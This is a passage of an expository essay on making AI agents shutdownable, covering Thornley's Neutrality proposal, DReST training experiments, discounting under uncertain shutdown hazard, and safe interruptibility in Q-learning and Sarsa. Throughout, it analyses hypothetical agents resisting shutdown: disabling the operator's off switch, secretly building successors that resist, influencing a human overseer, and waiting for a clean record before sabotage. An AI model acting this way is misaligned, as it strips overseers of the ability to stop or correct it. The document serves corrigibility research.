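
All four combinations of attitudes to elapsed time and shutdown are possible. Changing the weights can reverse a Neutrality+ agent's choice at step 100, but no set of positive weights can make the agent give up a letter to halve its hazard, because giving up a letter leaves it worse off at every length.

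The designers may have good reason to use non-geometric weights. If the true hazard is rising, weights that match it will make the agent plan sensibly for the time it is likely to have. Such an agent would differ from an expected reward maximiser only where its own actions affect the hazard, and unlike the compensated agent, it would not prepare for a future it won't see.

### Investment and recklessness

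One worry is that neutral agents won't invest. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn its user $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, or nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Either way, there is a 1% chance of shutdown after the first step. Taking the dollar is better if the agent is shut down then, and investing is better if it isn't, so Neutrality alone doesn't determine the choice. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3. With weights that match the actual chance of shutdown, the scores are 1 and 2.97, so the agent invests in both cases.

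Recklessness is harder to avoid. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance that its operators then shut it down, or steal $2, with a 99% chance that they do. If it survives, it earns another $100. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft only $3. But theft brings in a dollar more if the agent is shut down and a dollar more if it survives, so a neutral agent steals.

The threat of shutdown therefore can't deter a neutral agent. In the repeated games, an agent cooperated to keep the reward that future cooperation would bring. A neutral agent can still respond to a threat to cut its reward while it is running.

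Thornley concedes the problem but argues that it is recoverable. Because a neutral agent lets its operators shut it down, they can retrain it to prefer not to steal, and do the same for each other kind of misconduct they discover, so only POST has to be right the first time. This reply is less reassuring about misconduct that does irreversible damage before anyone can shut the agent down.

Neutral agents can still take care to avoid breaking down. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot wrecked by a car has not shut down. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot is certain to receive the signal at the fifth step. It can cross a road at once, with a 50% chance of collecting 4 units of utility and a 50% chance of being wrecked and collecting none, or it can wait one step, cross safely and collect 3. Every run lasts until the fifth step, so the robot compares an expected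 utility of 2 for crossing at once with 3 for waiting, and it waits.

### Incidental resistance and successor agents

A neutral agent may also prevent shutdown by accident. In Thornley's example, a paperclip-making agent builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. Building elsewhere would mean making fewer paperclips, so Neutrality doesn't require it. Thornley proposes installing several independent ways to shut the agent down, since the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance.

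In other cases, the agent resists because surviving would be evidence about its abilities. Suppose that surviving after resistance would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make ten paperclips at the second step instead of two. Resisting is then worse in a short run, with 0 paperclips against 1 for allowing shutdown, but better in a long run, with 10 against 3. Thornley notes that Neutrality no longer requires the agent to allow shutdown. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent should resist, because the totals are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown.

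Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his version of the example, the feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of a second step from 10% to only 10.01%. He also expects agents to be less certain about human cooperation than about their own power. Surviving without resistance would be evidence that people were willing to let the agent pursue its goals, which would favour allowing shutdown.

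The agent could also build successors that resist shutdown on its behalf. Thornley thinks it would usually copy itself, because copying takes few resources, and the copies would be neutral too. To produce a capable successor that wasn't neutral, it would probably have to train one. It would then face its own alignment problem, and people could notice the training more easily than copying.

Secrecy complicates this reply. Suppose an agent can build a successor openly or in secret. Even if nobody shuts the original down, people who know about the successor may fight it. Secrecy can therefore give the agent a better outcome if it runs for a long time, besides making that more likely. Thornley could answer that if the agent survived after acting openly, this would suggest that humans were cooperating, but that answer depends on what the agent would infer from an event it considers very unlikely.

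Neutrality+ agents can manage the news as well. In Thornley's version, an agent will earn nothing at its last step after bad news and $3 after good news, but after good news its operators will probably shut it down before it can collect. It can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only after good news. The robot raises the agent's expected earnings from $2.50 to about $3.33 if the run is long and leaves them unchanged if the run is short, so the agent builds it if doing so is free. If the agent weights long and short runs equally, it won't build the robot at a cost above about 42 cents.

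If the agent waited until the good news arrived, it would not give up any resources to resist shutdown. Yet beforehand it would give up resources to commit itself to resisting, so its preferences are inconsistent over time. Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents violate the independence axiom for this reason. He thinks the danger is limited because binding commitments use resources and the ones that use the fewest will usually be easy to see.

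### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way of training agents to satisfy POST. Their method, *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* or DReST, puts an agent through a series of rounds in the same environment and reduces its reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. In round i, a coin of value c earns

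λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in its first two rounds gets 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing it again and 1.11 times for switching. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

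They trained agents in small grids containing coins and a button that delayed shutdown. In the main example, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 rounds. The ordinary agents learned to press the button almost every time. The DReST agents learned to press it about half the time and to take the best coin available whether or not they pressed it. They learned this about as quickly as the ordinary agents learned their task.

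Each of these agents was trained in a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour would carry over to new grids. They trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with layouts not seen in training. They measured *usefulness*, the share of available coins that an agent collects given the length it has chosen, and *neutrality*, how evenly it chooses between lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split between two.

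| Agent | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents were both more neutral and more useful on new grids than the agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training grids. The PPO agent with an ordinary reward scored higher than its DReST counterpart on the training grids (0.95 to 0.89), but its score fell more on the new ones.

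They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 with larger coin values. With an ordinary reward, the model chose the longer run and the better coin every time. With DReST, it chose the longer run 436 times and the shorter one 564 times, and always took the best coin for whichever length it chose.

An operator wouldn't want an agent that delays its shutdown half the time. The safety argument therefore depends on whether an agent that chooses randomly between fixed lengths also satisfies Neutrality in uncertain situations. Cullen and colleagues ran a first test of this with 100 prompts in which the model could influence a human overseer's decision about when to shut it down. In their sample prompt, a model that leaves the overseer alone has a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a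 late one with 46. If it influences the overseer, it has a 25% chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of a late one with 30.

Influencing the overseer yields slightly more coins on average, 24.5 versus 23.5. Leaving the overseer alone yields more at each length, so a neutral agent would never use its influence. The model with ordinary training influenced the overseer in 91% of the tests, and the DReST model did so in 47%. That is a large reduction, but a model that had learned to pick between the two options at random would do so about half the time. The prompt may also have affected the results, since it included the statement that influence would bring a higher expected value.

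The training might also teach something other than Neutrality. An agent could pick the length of a run at random at the start and then plan around it. If a bystander sometimes pressed the delay button at random, this agent would have a reason to stop the bystander from spoiling its plan, even though it began with no preference about length. Cullen and colleagues trained their agents only where the outcome of each action was certain, and leave broader tests of Neutrality+ to future work.

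Even if a test in small grids succeeded, the behaviour might not generalise to much more capable agents. Sceptics can argue that if training could reliably instil POST in such agents, it could instil honesty just as reliably, which would make POST unnecessary. Thornley argues that POST is a simple condition and that trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts, whereas human preferences are complex and hard to reward accurately. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well POST and its alternatives generalise.

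### Telling an agent to keep its hazard constant

Instructing the transcriber to keep its own chance of shutdown at 1% per step, which might seem simpler, would give it reasons to manipulate or remove the operator. The operator reads the transcripts and reacts to them, so the chance of shutdown would keep changing. If the work were excellent, the operator would become less likely to press the button, and the transcriber would have a reason to stir up fears about AI to bring the chance back up. If the transcriber began inventing text, the operator would want to stop it, and it would have a reason to interfere. Its most dependable solution would be to get rid of the operator and wire the button to a random device with a 1% chance of triggering it at each step.

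If the probability of shutdown were fixed, the agent's hazard would be constant, but the button would be useless to the operator because bad behaviour would no longer make a shutdown more likely.

Thornley agrees that agents shouldn't hold their chance of shutdown constant in every situation. His requirement applies to the states in his First Theorem, where the agent's actions affect nothing except that chance and the agent should have no preference among them. Writing better transcripts also makes a shutdown less likely, but it changes the work too, so the agent is free to prefer it. Replacing the operator with a random device would take effort that the agent could have spent copying letters. Unless the operator is hindering its work in some other way, a Neutrality+ agent would be worse off at every run length if it made the replacement, so it would keep the operator.

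## When the agent does not know the hazard

So far the transcriber has known its hazard. But few operators could state the chance of shutdown to the nearest percentage point, and an agent that has to estimate that chance can use the fact that it is still running as evidence.

Suppose the operator has two systems, a risky one that shuts an agent down with probability 5% after each step and a safe one that never does. A coin toss decides which of them the transcriber runs on, and nobody tells it the result. The hazard is constant either way. An agent on the risky system has a 0.95^50 chance of lasting 50 steps, or about 7.7%, while an agent on the safe system is certain to last that long. If the transcriber began with even odds, then after 50 steps it should believe that it is on the risky system with probability

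0.077/(0.077 + 1), or about 7%.

The agent's estimate of the chance of shutdown at the next step has fallen from 2.5% to about 0.36%. By its own estimate, its prospects are now better than they were at the start, although only the number of steps it has survived has changed.

### Survival as evidence of safety

The same thing happens with any uncertainty about a constant hazard. Let p(λ) be the agent's *prior*, the probability density it gives to each hazard rate λ before it starts. An agent with hazard rate λ lasts until time t with probability e^(−λt), so after surviving that long the agent's density is proportional to p(λ) × e^(−λt). The second factor shrinks high hazards more than low ones. Differentiating the mean of this distribution gives

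d/dt E[λ | running at t] = −Var(λ | running at t).

The expected hazard therefore falls at a rate equal to the variance of the agent's beliefs about the hazard. It stays constant only if that variance is zero, meaning the agent already knows the hazard.

Sozou worked out the consequences for discounting in 1998. He started with an exponential prior, p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has mean k and gives the most weight to hazards near zero. To find the chance of surviving to t, we average e^(−λt) over this prior:

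s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt),

where the integral runs over all λ from zero up. This is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists fit to the choices of people and pigeons. A known hazard gives an exponential curve, but an average of many exponential curves is not itself exponential, because the steep ones die away and leave the shallow ones.

The expected hazard under this prior is −s′(t)/s(t) = k/(1+kt). With k = 0.05, it is 5% at the start, 2.5% after 20 steps and 0.5% after 180. The falling hazard in the earlier tables, 1/(50 + n), closely matches the expected hazard under an exponential prior with a mean of 2%.

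A gamma prior is more flexible. It has a shape a, a rate b and a mean of a/b. Schultheis and colleagues give the survival function as 1/(1+t/b)^a and the expected hazard after t steps as a/(b+t). The exponential prior is the special case a = 1. The table compares several beliefs, all with an initial mean hazard of 5%.

| Belief at the start | Expected hazard at the start | After 20 steps | After 180 steps | Expected remaining steps at the start | After 20 steps | After 180 steps |
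|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazard of 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Anything from 4% to 6%, equally likely | 5% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Gamma, shape 2 and rate 40 | 5% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 40 | 60 | 220 |
| Anything from 0 to 10%, equally likely | 5% | 3.4% | 0.6% | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Exponential | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

An agent that is sure its hazard is at least 4% learns little by surviving. The longer an agent survives, the closer its expected hazard gets to the lowest hazard its prior allows, so the large changes come from priors that give non-negligible probability to hazards near zero.

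With the gamma prior of shape 2, the expected remaining running time is 40 + t steps, so it grows by one for each step survived. It starts at 40 instead of 20 because the agent averages running times, and a very low hazard raises that average far more than an equally likely high one lowers it.

Under the exponential prior, the average is infinite. Schultheis and colleagues prove that total expected reward is finite under a gamma prior if rewards are bounded and the shape parameter exceeds 1. If the shape is 1 (the exponential prior) or less, a steady positive reward has infinite value, as it did under the falling hazard.

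The transcriber's stake in staying on also grows, whereas under a known hazard it stayed constant. If it is perfectly patient, earns 1 per step and has the gamma prior of shape 2, its future is worth 40 letters at the start and about 1,040 at the thousandth letter. Learning that a shutdown was imminent would be evidence of a high hazard and would halve both figures. The transcriber would still gain 26 times as much by blocking the shutdown at the thousandth letter as at the first.

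### Changing choices without changing plans

An agent whose exponential prior has a mean of 5% can take 20 units of reward now or wait ten steps for 23. At the start, it estimates a 67% chance of lasting ten steps, so the 23 is worth about 15 and it takes the 20. If it survives 100 steps and gets the same offer, it estimates a 92% chance of lasting ten more, so the 23 is worth about 21 and it waits. It switches from taking the 20 to waiting after about 47 steps. An agent that knew its hazard was 5% would take the 20 every time.

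The uncertain agent could have predicted the switch. At the start, 20 units at step 100 are worth 20/6, or 3.33, to the agent, and 23 units at step 110 are worth 23/6.5, or 3.54. It therefore plans to wait for the 23 units, and it does wait if it is still running at step 100. Its plan for step 100 matters only in that case, so when it plans, it already accounts for what it would learn about the hazard by surviving that long.

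Halevy (2005) proves that his condition for time consistency still applies to a Bayesian agent that is unsure of its hazard, except that s is averaged over the prior.

His Theorem 2 explains why such an agent can look hyperbolic. Let ρ be its pure rate of time preference and r(t) its expected hazard at t. Viewed from the start, one unit of value at t is worth as much as

exp(ρτ + ∫ r(x) dx)

units at t + τ, where the integral runs from t to t + τ. If we postpone both dates, the exponent changes at the rate r(t+τ) − r(t). The agent therefore demands less compensation for the same delay when the delay lies further off, which Halevy calls *diminishing impatience*, if and only if the hazard is falling. Its preferences are consistent but not stationary, so they can't be time invariant either.

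An agent that is uncertain about the hazard would abandon its plans, as the hyperbolic agent discussed earlier does, only if it restarted its discount curve at every step and ignored the steps it had already survived.

Because the agent is consistent over time, Sozou's model cannot explain why people change their minds as a date approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin discuss someone who decides in February to do a seven-hour tax return on April 1 instead of an eight-hour one on April 15, and who then puts it off when April 1 arrives. They point out that Sozou compared choices between different pairs of dates, all made at one moment, and that his model predicts no such change of mind. They argue that under his model the taxpayer should become even more determined to do the work on April 1, because the conditional hazard has fallen. By Halevy's result, though, the relative value of the two dates does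 not change. Dasgupta and Maskin instead explain the change of mind by the chance that a reward will arrive early, which shrinks as the waiting time runs out.

An agent's expected hazard can fall while its true hazard rises, because the agent learns from surviving. Halevy considers someone whose hazard at time t is θe^(ct), where c is the rate of ageing and θ is the person's unknown *frailty*, demographers' term for an individual's constant multiplier on the risk of death. For an AI agent, the ageing term might represent an operator gradually losing patience. If the prior for θ is exponential, the expected hazard falls as long as c is below the prior mean.

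If the mean is 5% and c is 2%, the expected hazard starts at 5% and falls towards 2%, while the actual hazard grows by about 2% per step. If c is also 5%, learning and ageing cancel exactly. The agent then expects a 5% hazard at every date and ignores elapsed time, even though the true hazard is growing and the agent does not know its value.

Halevy cites surveys of older people as partial support. Respondents estimated their chance of reaching a given age quite accurately but overestimated their chance of surviving from that age to a later one. He suggests that they may expect to revise their view of their frailty considerably as they age.

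Learning also makes an agent's early good behavior weaker evidence that it will leave the off switch alone. When the transcriber had a discount factor of 0.99 and knew its hazard, the 20-step job of disabling the operator's system was worth starting either at once or never. Suppose instead that it assigns a 95% probability to a hazard of 20%, at which the job isn't worth doing, and 5% to a hazard of 1%, at which it is. Its best plan is to copy letters first and start disabling the system if it is still running after 18 steps, when it will put the probability of the lower hazard at about 71%. Given its initial beliefs, it has only about a 6% chance of running that long. If it does, it will start disabling the system after a spotless record, even though neither the hazard nor its options have changed.

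### Training agents for an unknown hazard

Fedus and colleagues built a learning agent on Sozou's idea. Standard algorithms learn values for one exponential discount factor at a time. Their method uses the fact that a hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of exponential ones:

1/(1+kt) = ∫ (1/k) g^(1/k − 1) × g^t dg,

where g runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the chance of surviving one step. The agent learns a separate value for each of several settings of g, all within one neural network, and adds them up with these weights.

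They tested it in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent's only decision is which path to follow. Path number i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, so longer paths give more reward in total but less per step. In each test episode, the environment draws a hazard from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05 and applies it at every step. The agent never observes this hazard and trains without any risk, so only its discount curve accounts for the danger.

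The true expected reward of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table compares this with the path's value under a single discount factor of 0.975.

| Path | Steps | Reward | True expected reward | Value with a discount factor of 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 225 | 15 | 1.22 | 0.05 |

An agent using the single factor picks a best path correctly but treats the longest one as almost worthless, even though some episodes are safe enough for it to reach the end of that path. Averaged over the paths, the squared error was 0.566 for this factor and 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent. A factor of 0.95, which is close to assuming that the hazard always equals its mean, gave an error of 1.461. Factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.75 gave errors of 2.253, 2.288 and 2.809.

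The hyperbolic agent had the right prior in that test. When Fedus and colleagues gave it a prior mean of 0.1, twice the true one, its error rose to 0.493. The error was 0.814 with half the true mean and 1.281 with four times the true mean. The best single discount factor beat two of these three mistaken priors. When they drew the hazards from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's advantage over the 0.975 factor shrank, with errors of 0.235 and 0.266 respectively. Knowing that the hazard is uncertain helps a good deal if the agent assumes roughly the right distribution, and much less otherwise.

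The method outperformed Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned the same values and then acted on a single discount factor did nearly as well. Fedus and colleagues conclude that the gain came from learning over several time horizons at once, which seems to help the network represent the game. The games were also a poor test of hyperbolic discounting, since they contain little of the uncertain risk that would justify it.

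Pathworld also leaves out the effect of survival on later choices. The agent decides once, at the start, when it has no survival record. If it decided again at step 100, the same weights would be wrong because they would be based on its beliefs at step 0.

Schultheis and colleagues criticise the method for using one fixed policy throughout a run. Their solution takes elapsed time as an explicit input and uses a gamma prior whose shape exceeds 1. In one simulation, the agent has a steady income and can spend it for immediate reward or bank it to earn interest. At first it spends, because it might not be around to collect the interest. Once it has survived long enough to think the risk is low, it starts to invest. In another simulation, the agent can move a point along a line towards a small reward nearby or a large one further off. It moves the point to the small reward, keeps it there for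 a while, and eventually moves it towards the large one.

They also tried to infer the shape and rate of an agent's prior from when it switched actions. In their simulations, the error was lowest near the true parameters. An operator could in principle use the same approach to estimate how much risk an agent thinks it faces, provided the operator knew the agent's rewards and the agent acted optimally.

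Moghimi and colleagues adapted the method of Fedus and colleagues so that the weights change with time. If discount factor g_i starts with weight w_i, its weight at step t is

w_i × g_i^t / d(t),

where d(t) is the sum of w_i × g_i^t over all the factors. If we read each g_i as a possible chance of surviving one step, this is Bayes' rule: prior weight times the chance of surviving t steps, divided by the overall chance of surviving that long. Two factors of 0.9 and 0.99 that start with equal weights have weights of about 1% and 99% after 50 steps. The fixed policy would still give them equal weight.

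The time-consistent agent scored higher than the fixed-policy agent on 39 of 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. The mean improvement was 39.89% and the median was 18.14%. Part of the gain might have come from telling the agent the time, so Moghimi and colleagues also tested an agent that had this information but kept the old objective. The time-consistent agent still scored considerably higher. These results support using the corrected objective to train game-playing agents. They are weaker evidence of how well an agent would estimate a real risk of shutdown, because the discount curve was part of the training objective and the agents had no hidden hazard to discover.

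### Why a universal learner stops expecting to die

An agent with a broad enough prior will eventually become confident that it is safe even if it is not. Martin and colleagues prove this for the universal learner AIXI. They call an environment *safe* if the chance of death is zero after every history, and *risky* otherwise. Every risky environment has a safe twin, which produces the same observations in the same proportions but never kills the agent. We construct the twin by dividing the probability of each observation by the probability of surviving the step.

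If the true environment is safe, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to the correct value, zero (Theorem 9).

Theorem 10 compares AIXI's belief in a risky true environment with its belief in that environment's safe twin. At each step, the two environments assign the same relative probabilities to what the agent might see, but in the risky one the agent may also die and see nothing more. Each step AIXI survives therefore multiplies the risky-to-safe ratio of its beliefs by the probability of surviving that step in the risky environment. The ratio never rises, and it falls whenever AIXI survives a step that could have killed it. In the coin-toss example, where the safe system is the risky one's twin, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.95, then 0.9025, and reaches 0.077 after 50 steps.

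AIXI's estimated chance of death goes to zero in a risky environment too (Theorem 11). The proof shows that the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the safe twin's have a finite expected sum, so the differences must shrink to zero. It relies on the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives every computable environment some weight, and more to those that a shorter program can describe. The result doesn't extend to every Bayesian learner, since an agent whose prior excluded all hazards below 4% would never estimate its chance of death at less than 4%.

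An agent under a constant hazard also never reaches the limit in Theorem 11, because an agent with a 5% chance of death at every step is certain to die eventually. The gradual shift in Theorem 10 matters more for such an agent. As it survives more danger, it becomes more confident, and its behaviour departs further from that of an agent that knows the risk.

AIXI becomes confident only about the course of action it takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its belief that the cliff is deadly doesn't weaken. In their words, it learns that it "will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Similarly, a transcriber that had never opened a forbidden folder could go on believing that opening it would lead to shutdown, however long it ran, but it would come to doubt this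 if it opened the folder several times without consequence.

### Is the growing confidence a mistake?

Martin and colleagues call their result counterintuitive and attribute it to an *observation selection effect*, meaning that the agent receives evidence only under certain conditions. The only evidence that the agent is in the risky environment rather than an otherwise identical safe one would be its own death, which it cannot learn from.

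The agent should treat its survival as evidence about the hazard, even though it could never have observed anything else. A larger version of the coin-toss example shows why. Suppose the operator starts 1,000 transcribers and puts 500 on each system. After 50 steps, all 500 on the safe system are still running, along with about 38 on the risky one. About 7% of the survivors face a hazard, and by Bayes' rule each survivor should assign that probability to facing one. If they ignored their survival, they would all say 50%.

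The 38 agents still running on the risky system are nonetheless badly misinformed, since each is about 93% sure that it faces no hazard. Theorems 10 and 11 describe agents in this position, because both theorems assume that the environment is risky and then follow an agent that survives. If the 462 stopped agents could update too, each would be certain that it had been on the risky system, which would offset the survivors' increased confidence that they face no hazard. But only the operator sees that those agents stopped.

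The agent's reasoning is correct given its prior, but evidence may not correct a bad prior as it normally would. If the safe system never existed, the transcriber was wrong to give it a probability of 50%, and every step the transcriber survives makes the error worse. As long as it observes only its own survival, it can never revise its estimate of the hazard upwards.

Observing other agents removes this limitation. If all transcribers run on the same system, a single shutdown of another transcriber raises the survivor's probability that the system is the risky one from 7% to 100%. With a gamma prior, the change is more gradual. Each observed shutdown adds 1 to the shape, and each step that any agent runs adds 1 to the rate. After 50 steps, a transcriber that starts with shape 2 and rate 40 and watches only itself expects a hazard of 2/90, or 2.2%. If it also sees nine of ten other transcribers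 shut down over a combined 184 steps, its estimate is 11/274, or 4.0%, which is much closer to the 5% hazard that would typically produce such a record.

This evidence helps only to the extent that the agents share a hazard. If the operator assigned each transcriber to a system by a separate coin toss, and the transcribers knew this, the survivor would learn nothing about its own system from another agent's shutdown and would be right to keep its estimate at 7%.

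An operator who watches such a mixed group can make the opposite mistake. Among the 1,000 transcribers, the share of running agents that shut down at each step falls from 2.5% to about 0.36% over 50 steps, although no agent's hazard has changed. Halevy describes how labour economists found the same pattern in unemployment figures. People appeared less likely to leave unemployment the longer they had been out of work, and Salant and Lancaster argued that this could happen just because those who find jobs quickly leave the pool first. A falling shutdown rate across a fleet is therefore weak evidence that any single agent's hazard is falling.

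The operator could also mislead an agent by showing it only the logs of transcribers that are still running. To estimate the hazard, the agent would need to know how many transcribers had started, as well as how long the survivors had lasted. Without the starting number, the logs would have the same selection effect as the agent's own history, and more logs could make the agent more confident but no better informed.

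## When the agent learns from being interrupted

An agent that estimates its shutdown rate can treat its own survival as evidence about that rate. Many learning agents have no explicit beliefs about the rate and instead learn values from records of past runs. What they learn about being stopped therefore depends on how the training software records each stop.

### Recording a stop as an end or a cut

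Suppose the transcriber receives a reward of 1 per letter, has a discount factor of 0.99, and faces a 5% chance of shutdown after each step. It learns by bootstrapping, so after each step it moves its estimate v towards a target, which is normally 1 + 0.99v. Pardo and colleagues describe two ways to handle the last step of a run. If the software records a true end, the target is just 1, because no reward follows. If it records a cut in the data, the target is still 1 + 0.99v, as if the run had continued.

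If shutdowns are recorded as ends, the estimate converges to the solution of v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.95 × v, which is about 17. If they are recorded as cuts, it converges to the solution of v = 1 + 0.99v, which is 100. The second equation doesn't include the hazard, so the agent can't learn it from those records, however many of its runs end in shutdown.

Utility indifference produced the same second equation by compensating the agent for shutdown, and the equation has the same effect here on whether the agent disables the off switch. Suppose the transcriber can disable the operator's system in one step, during which it copies nothing. If it learned from ends, disabling the system is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 100, or about 94, compared with 17 for copying under the hazard. If it learned from cuts, disabling is worth 99 and copying 100, so it leaves the system alone. But it also plans as badly as the compensated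 agent, because it prepares for a future it probably won't see. DReST training differs because it changes the reward, not just how the software records a stop.

Engineers mostly draw this distinction for reasons unrelated to off switches. They often stop training runs early to expose the agent to more varied situations. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in short runs and recorded the time limit as a cut. Although the runs lasted only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million. Another version was given information about its 300-step limit, and it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance.

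*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments, calls the two cases termination and truncation. If a race terminates after a set number of laps, the agent should optimise for that number, but if the software only truncates the race, the agent learns to drive as if it would continue. *rl-triton* (2026), a package for running these calculations on graphics processors, still makes this distinction, using a value of zero after a termination and a separately supplied estimate after a truncation.

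Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any stop that the environment didn't cause. The designers decide whether an operator's shutdown counts as part of the environment. Bootstrapping after a shutdown also requires a good estimate of what would have come next. If an operator always stops a robot at the edge of a cliff, the robot never finds out what lies beyond, so its estimate for the edge remains a guess that experience can't correct.

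### The warehouse robot

The best-known theory of learning under interruption deals with pauses. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to stop it and carry it in, so it gets nothing for that trip. If the two jobs take equally long, the robot averages 0.6 per job by staying in and 0.5 by going out. It therefore learns to stay in, although the designers set the rewards so that it would go out.

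Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption part of the agent's behaviour instead of part of its environment. Their *interruption scheme* has three components:

- An initiation function I gives the probability, after each possible history, that an interruption should begin. It might be 1 when someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise.
- An interruption policy dictates what the agent does while interrupted, such as stepping back from a cliff.
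- A number θ between 0 and 1 limits how often the interruption takes effect.

At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and its own policy otherwise. The learning algorithm treats an interruption as if the agent had decided to do something different.

The agent's own policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a way to raise θ towards 1 that still lets the agent learn to act optimally on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. More exactly, from the situations the agent reaches while people are interrupting it, the value of its own policy without further interruptions must approach the value of the best uninterrupted policy. The strong version of the definition requires the gap between these values to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that the gap's average over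 time does.

A safely interruptible agent may have to accept less reward than it could get. Orseau and Armstrong show this with an agent that has γ = 0.5 and starts in state 1. In state 1, action *a* gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state 2, where *a* gives 1 again. Action *b* gives 0.9 in state 1 and keeps the agent there. Interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take *b* for a reward of 0.

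If nobody interrupts the agent, always choosing *a* is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If an interruption takes effect at least half the time in state 2, the same policy is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, where the last term assumes no interruptions after the second step. Staying in state 1 and choosing *b* forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive therefore stays in state 1, where nobody can interrupt it, whereas a safely interruptible agent has to choose *a*.

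### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

*Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes an action, receives r and arrives in state s′. The two algorithms move the old estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action available in s′.
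- Sarsa uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose that instead of shutting the transcriber down, the operator forces it to idle with a 5% chance at each step. Under Q-learning, the forced idle steps update only the agent's value for idling, which earns no reward on that step and is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. The target for copying uses the value of the best next action, which is to copy again, even if the operator then forces the agent to idle. Copying is therefore worth 100. Disabling the operator's system takes a step without copying and is worth 99, so the agent has no reason to do it.

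Under Sarsa, the forced steps do lower the value of always copying, to about 95, because 5% of the actions that follow are idle. Disabling the system is worth 99, because the agent can then copy without interruption from the next step on. A Sarsa agent that discovers this option will therefore disable the system.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. Their version computes its target using an a′ drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different action. The forced steps then no longer affect the value of copying. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense, and that ordinary Sarsa isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

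| How the operator stops the transcriber | How it learns | Value of always copying | Value of first disabling the system | Does it disable the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, 5% chance per step | Software records an end | 17 | 94 | Yes |
| Shutdown, 5% chance per step | Software records a cut | 100 | 99 | No |
| One-step pause, 5% chance per step | Sarsa | 95 | 99 | Yes |
| One-step pause, 5% chance per step | Q-learning or modified Sarsa | 100 | 99 | No |

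The first row also holds for Q-learning, because there is no best next action after a permanent shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems for these algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which a permanently shut-down agent can't do. Their results about pauses therefore don't carry over to shutdowns unless the software records a shutdown as a cut.

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes a more elaborate way to continue the run. When someone presses the button, a person takes control of the robot's body while the learning agent carries on in a simulation of its surroundings, where it keeps earning reward. The agent can then learn from simulated future rewards, whereas cutting the run would leave it with only an estimate of them. When the person hands back control, a copy of the agent with learning switched off steers the body back to a state with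 the highest reward seen so far. The learning agent leaves the simulation only after that, so it doesn't learn that an interruption means spending time getting back to its task.

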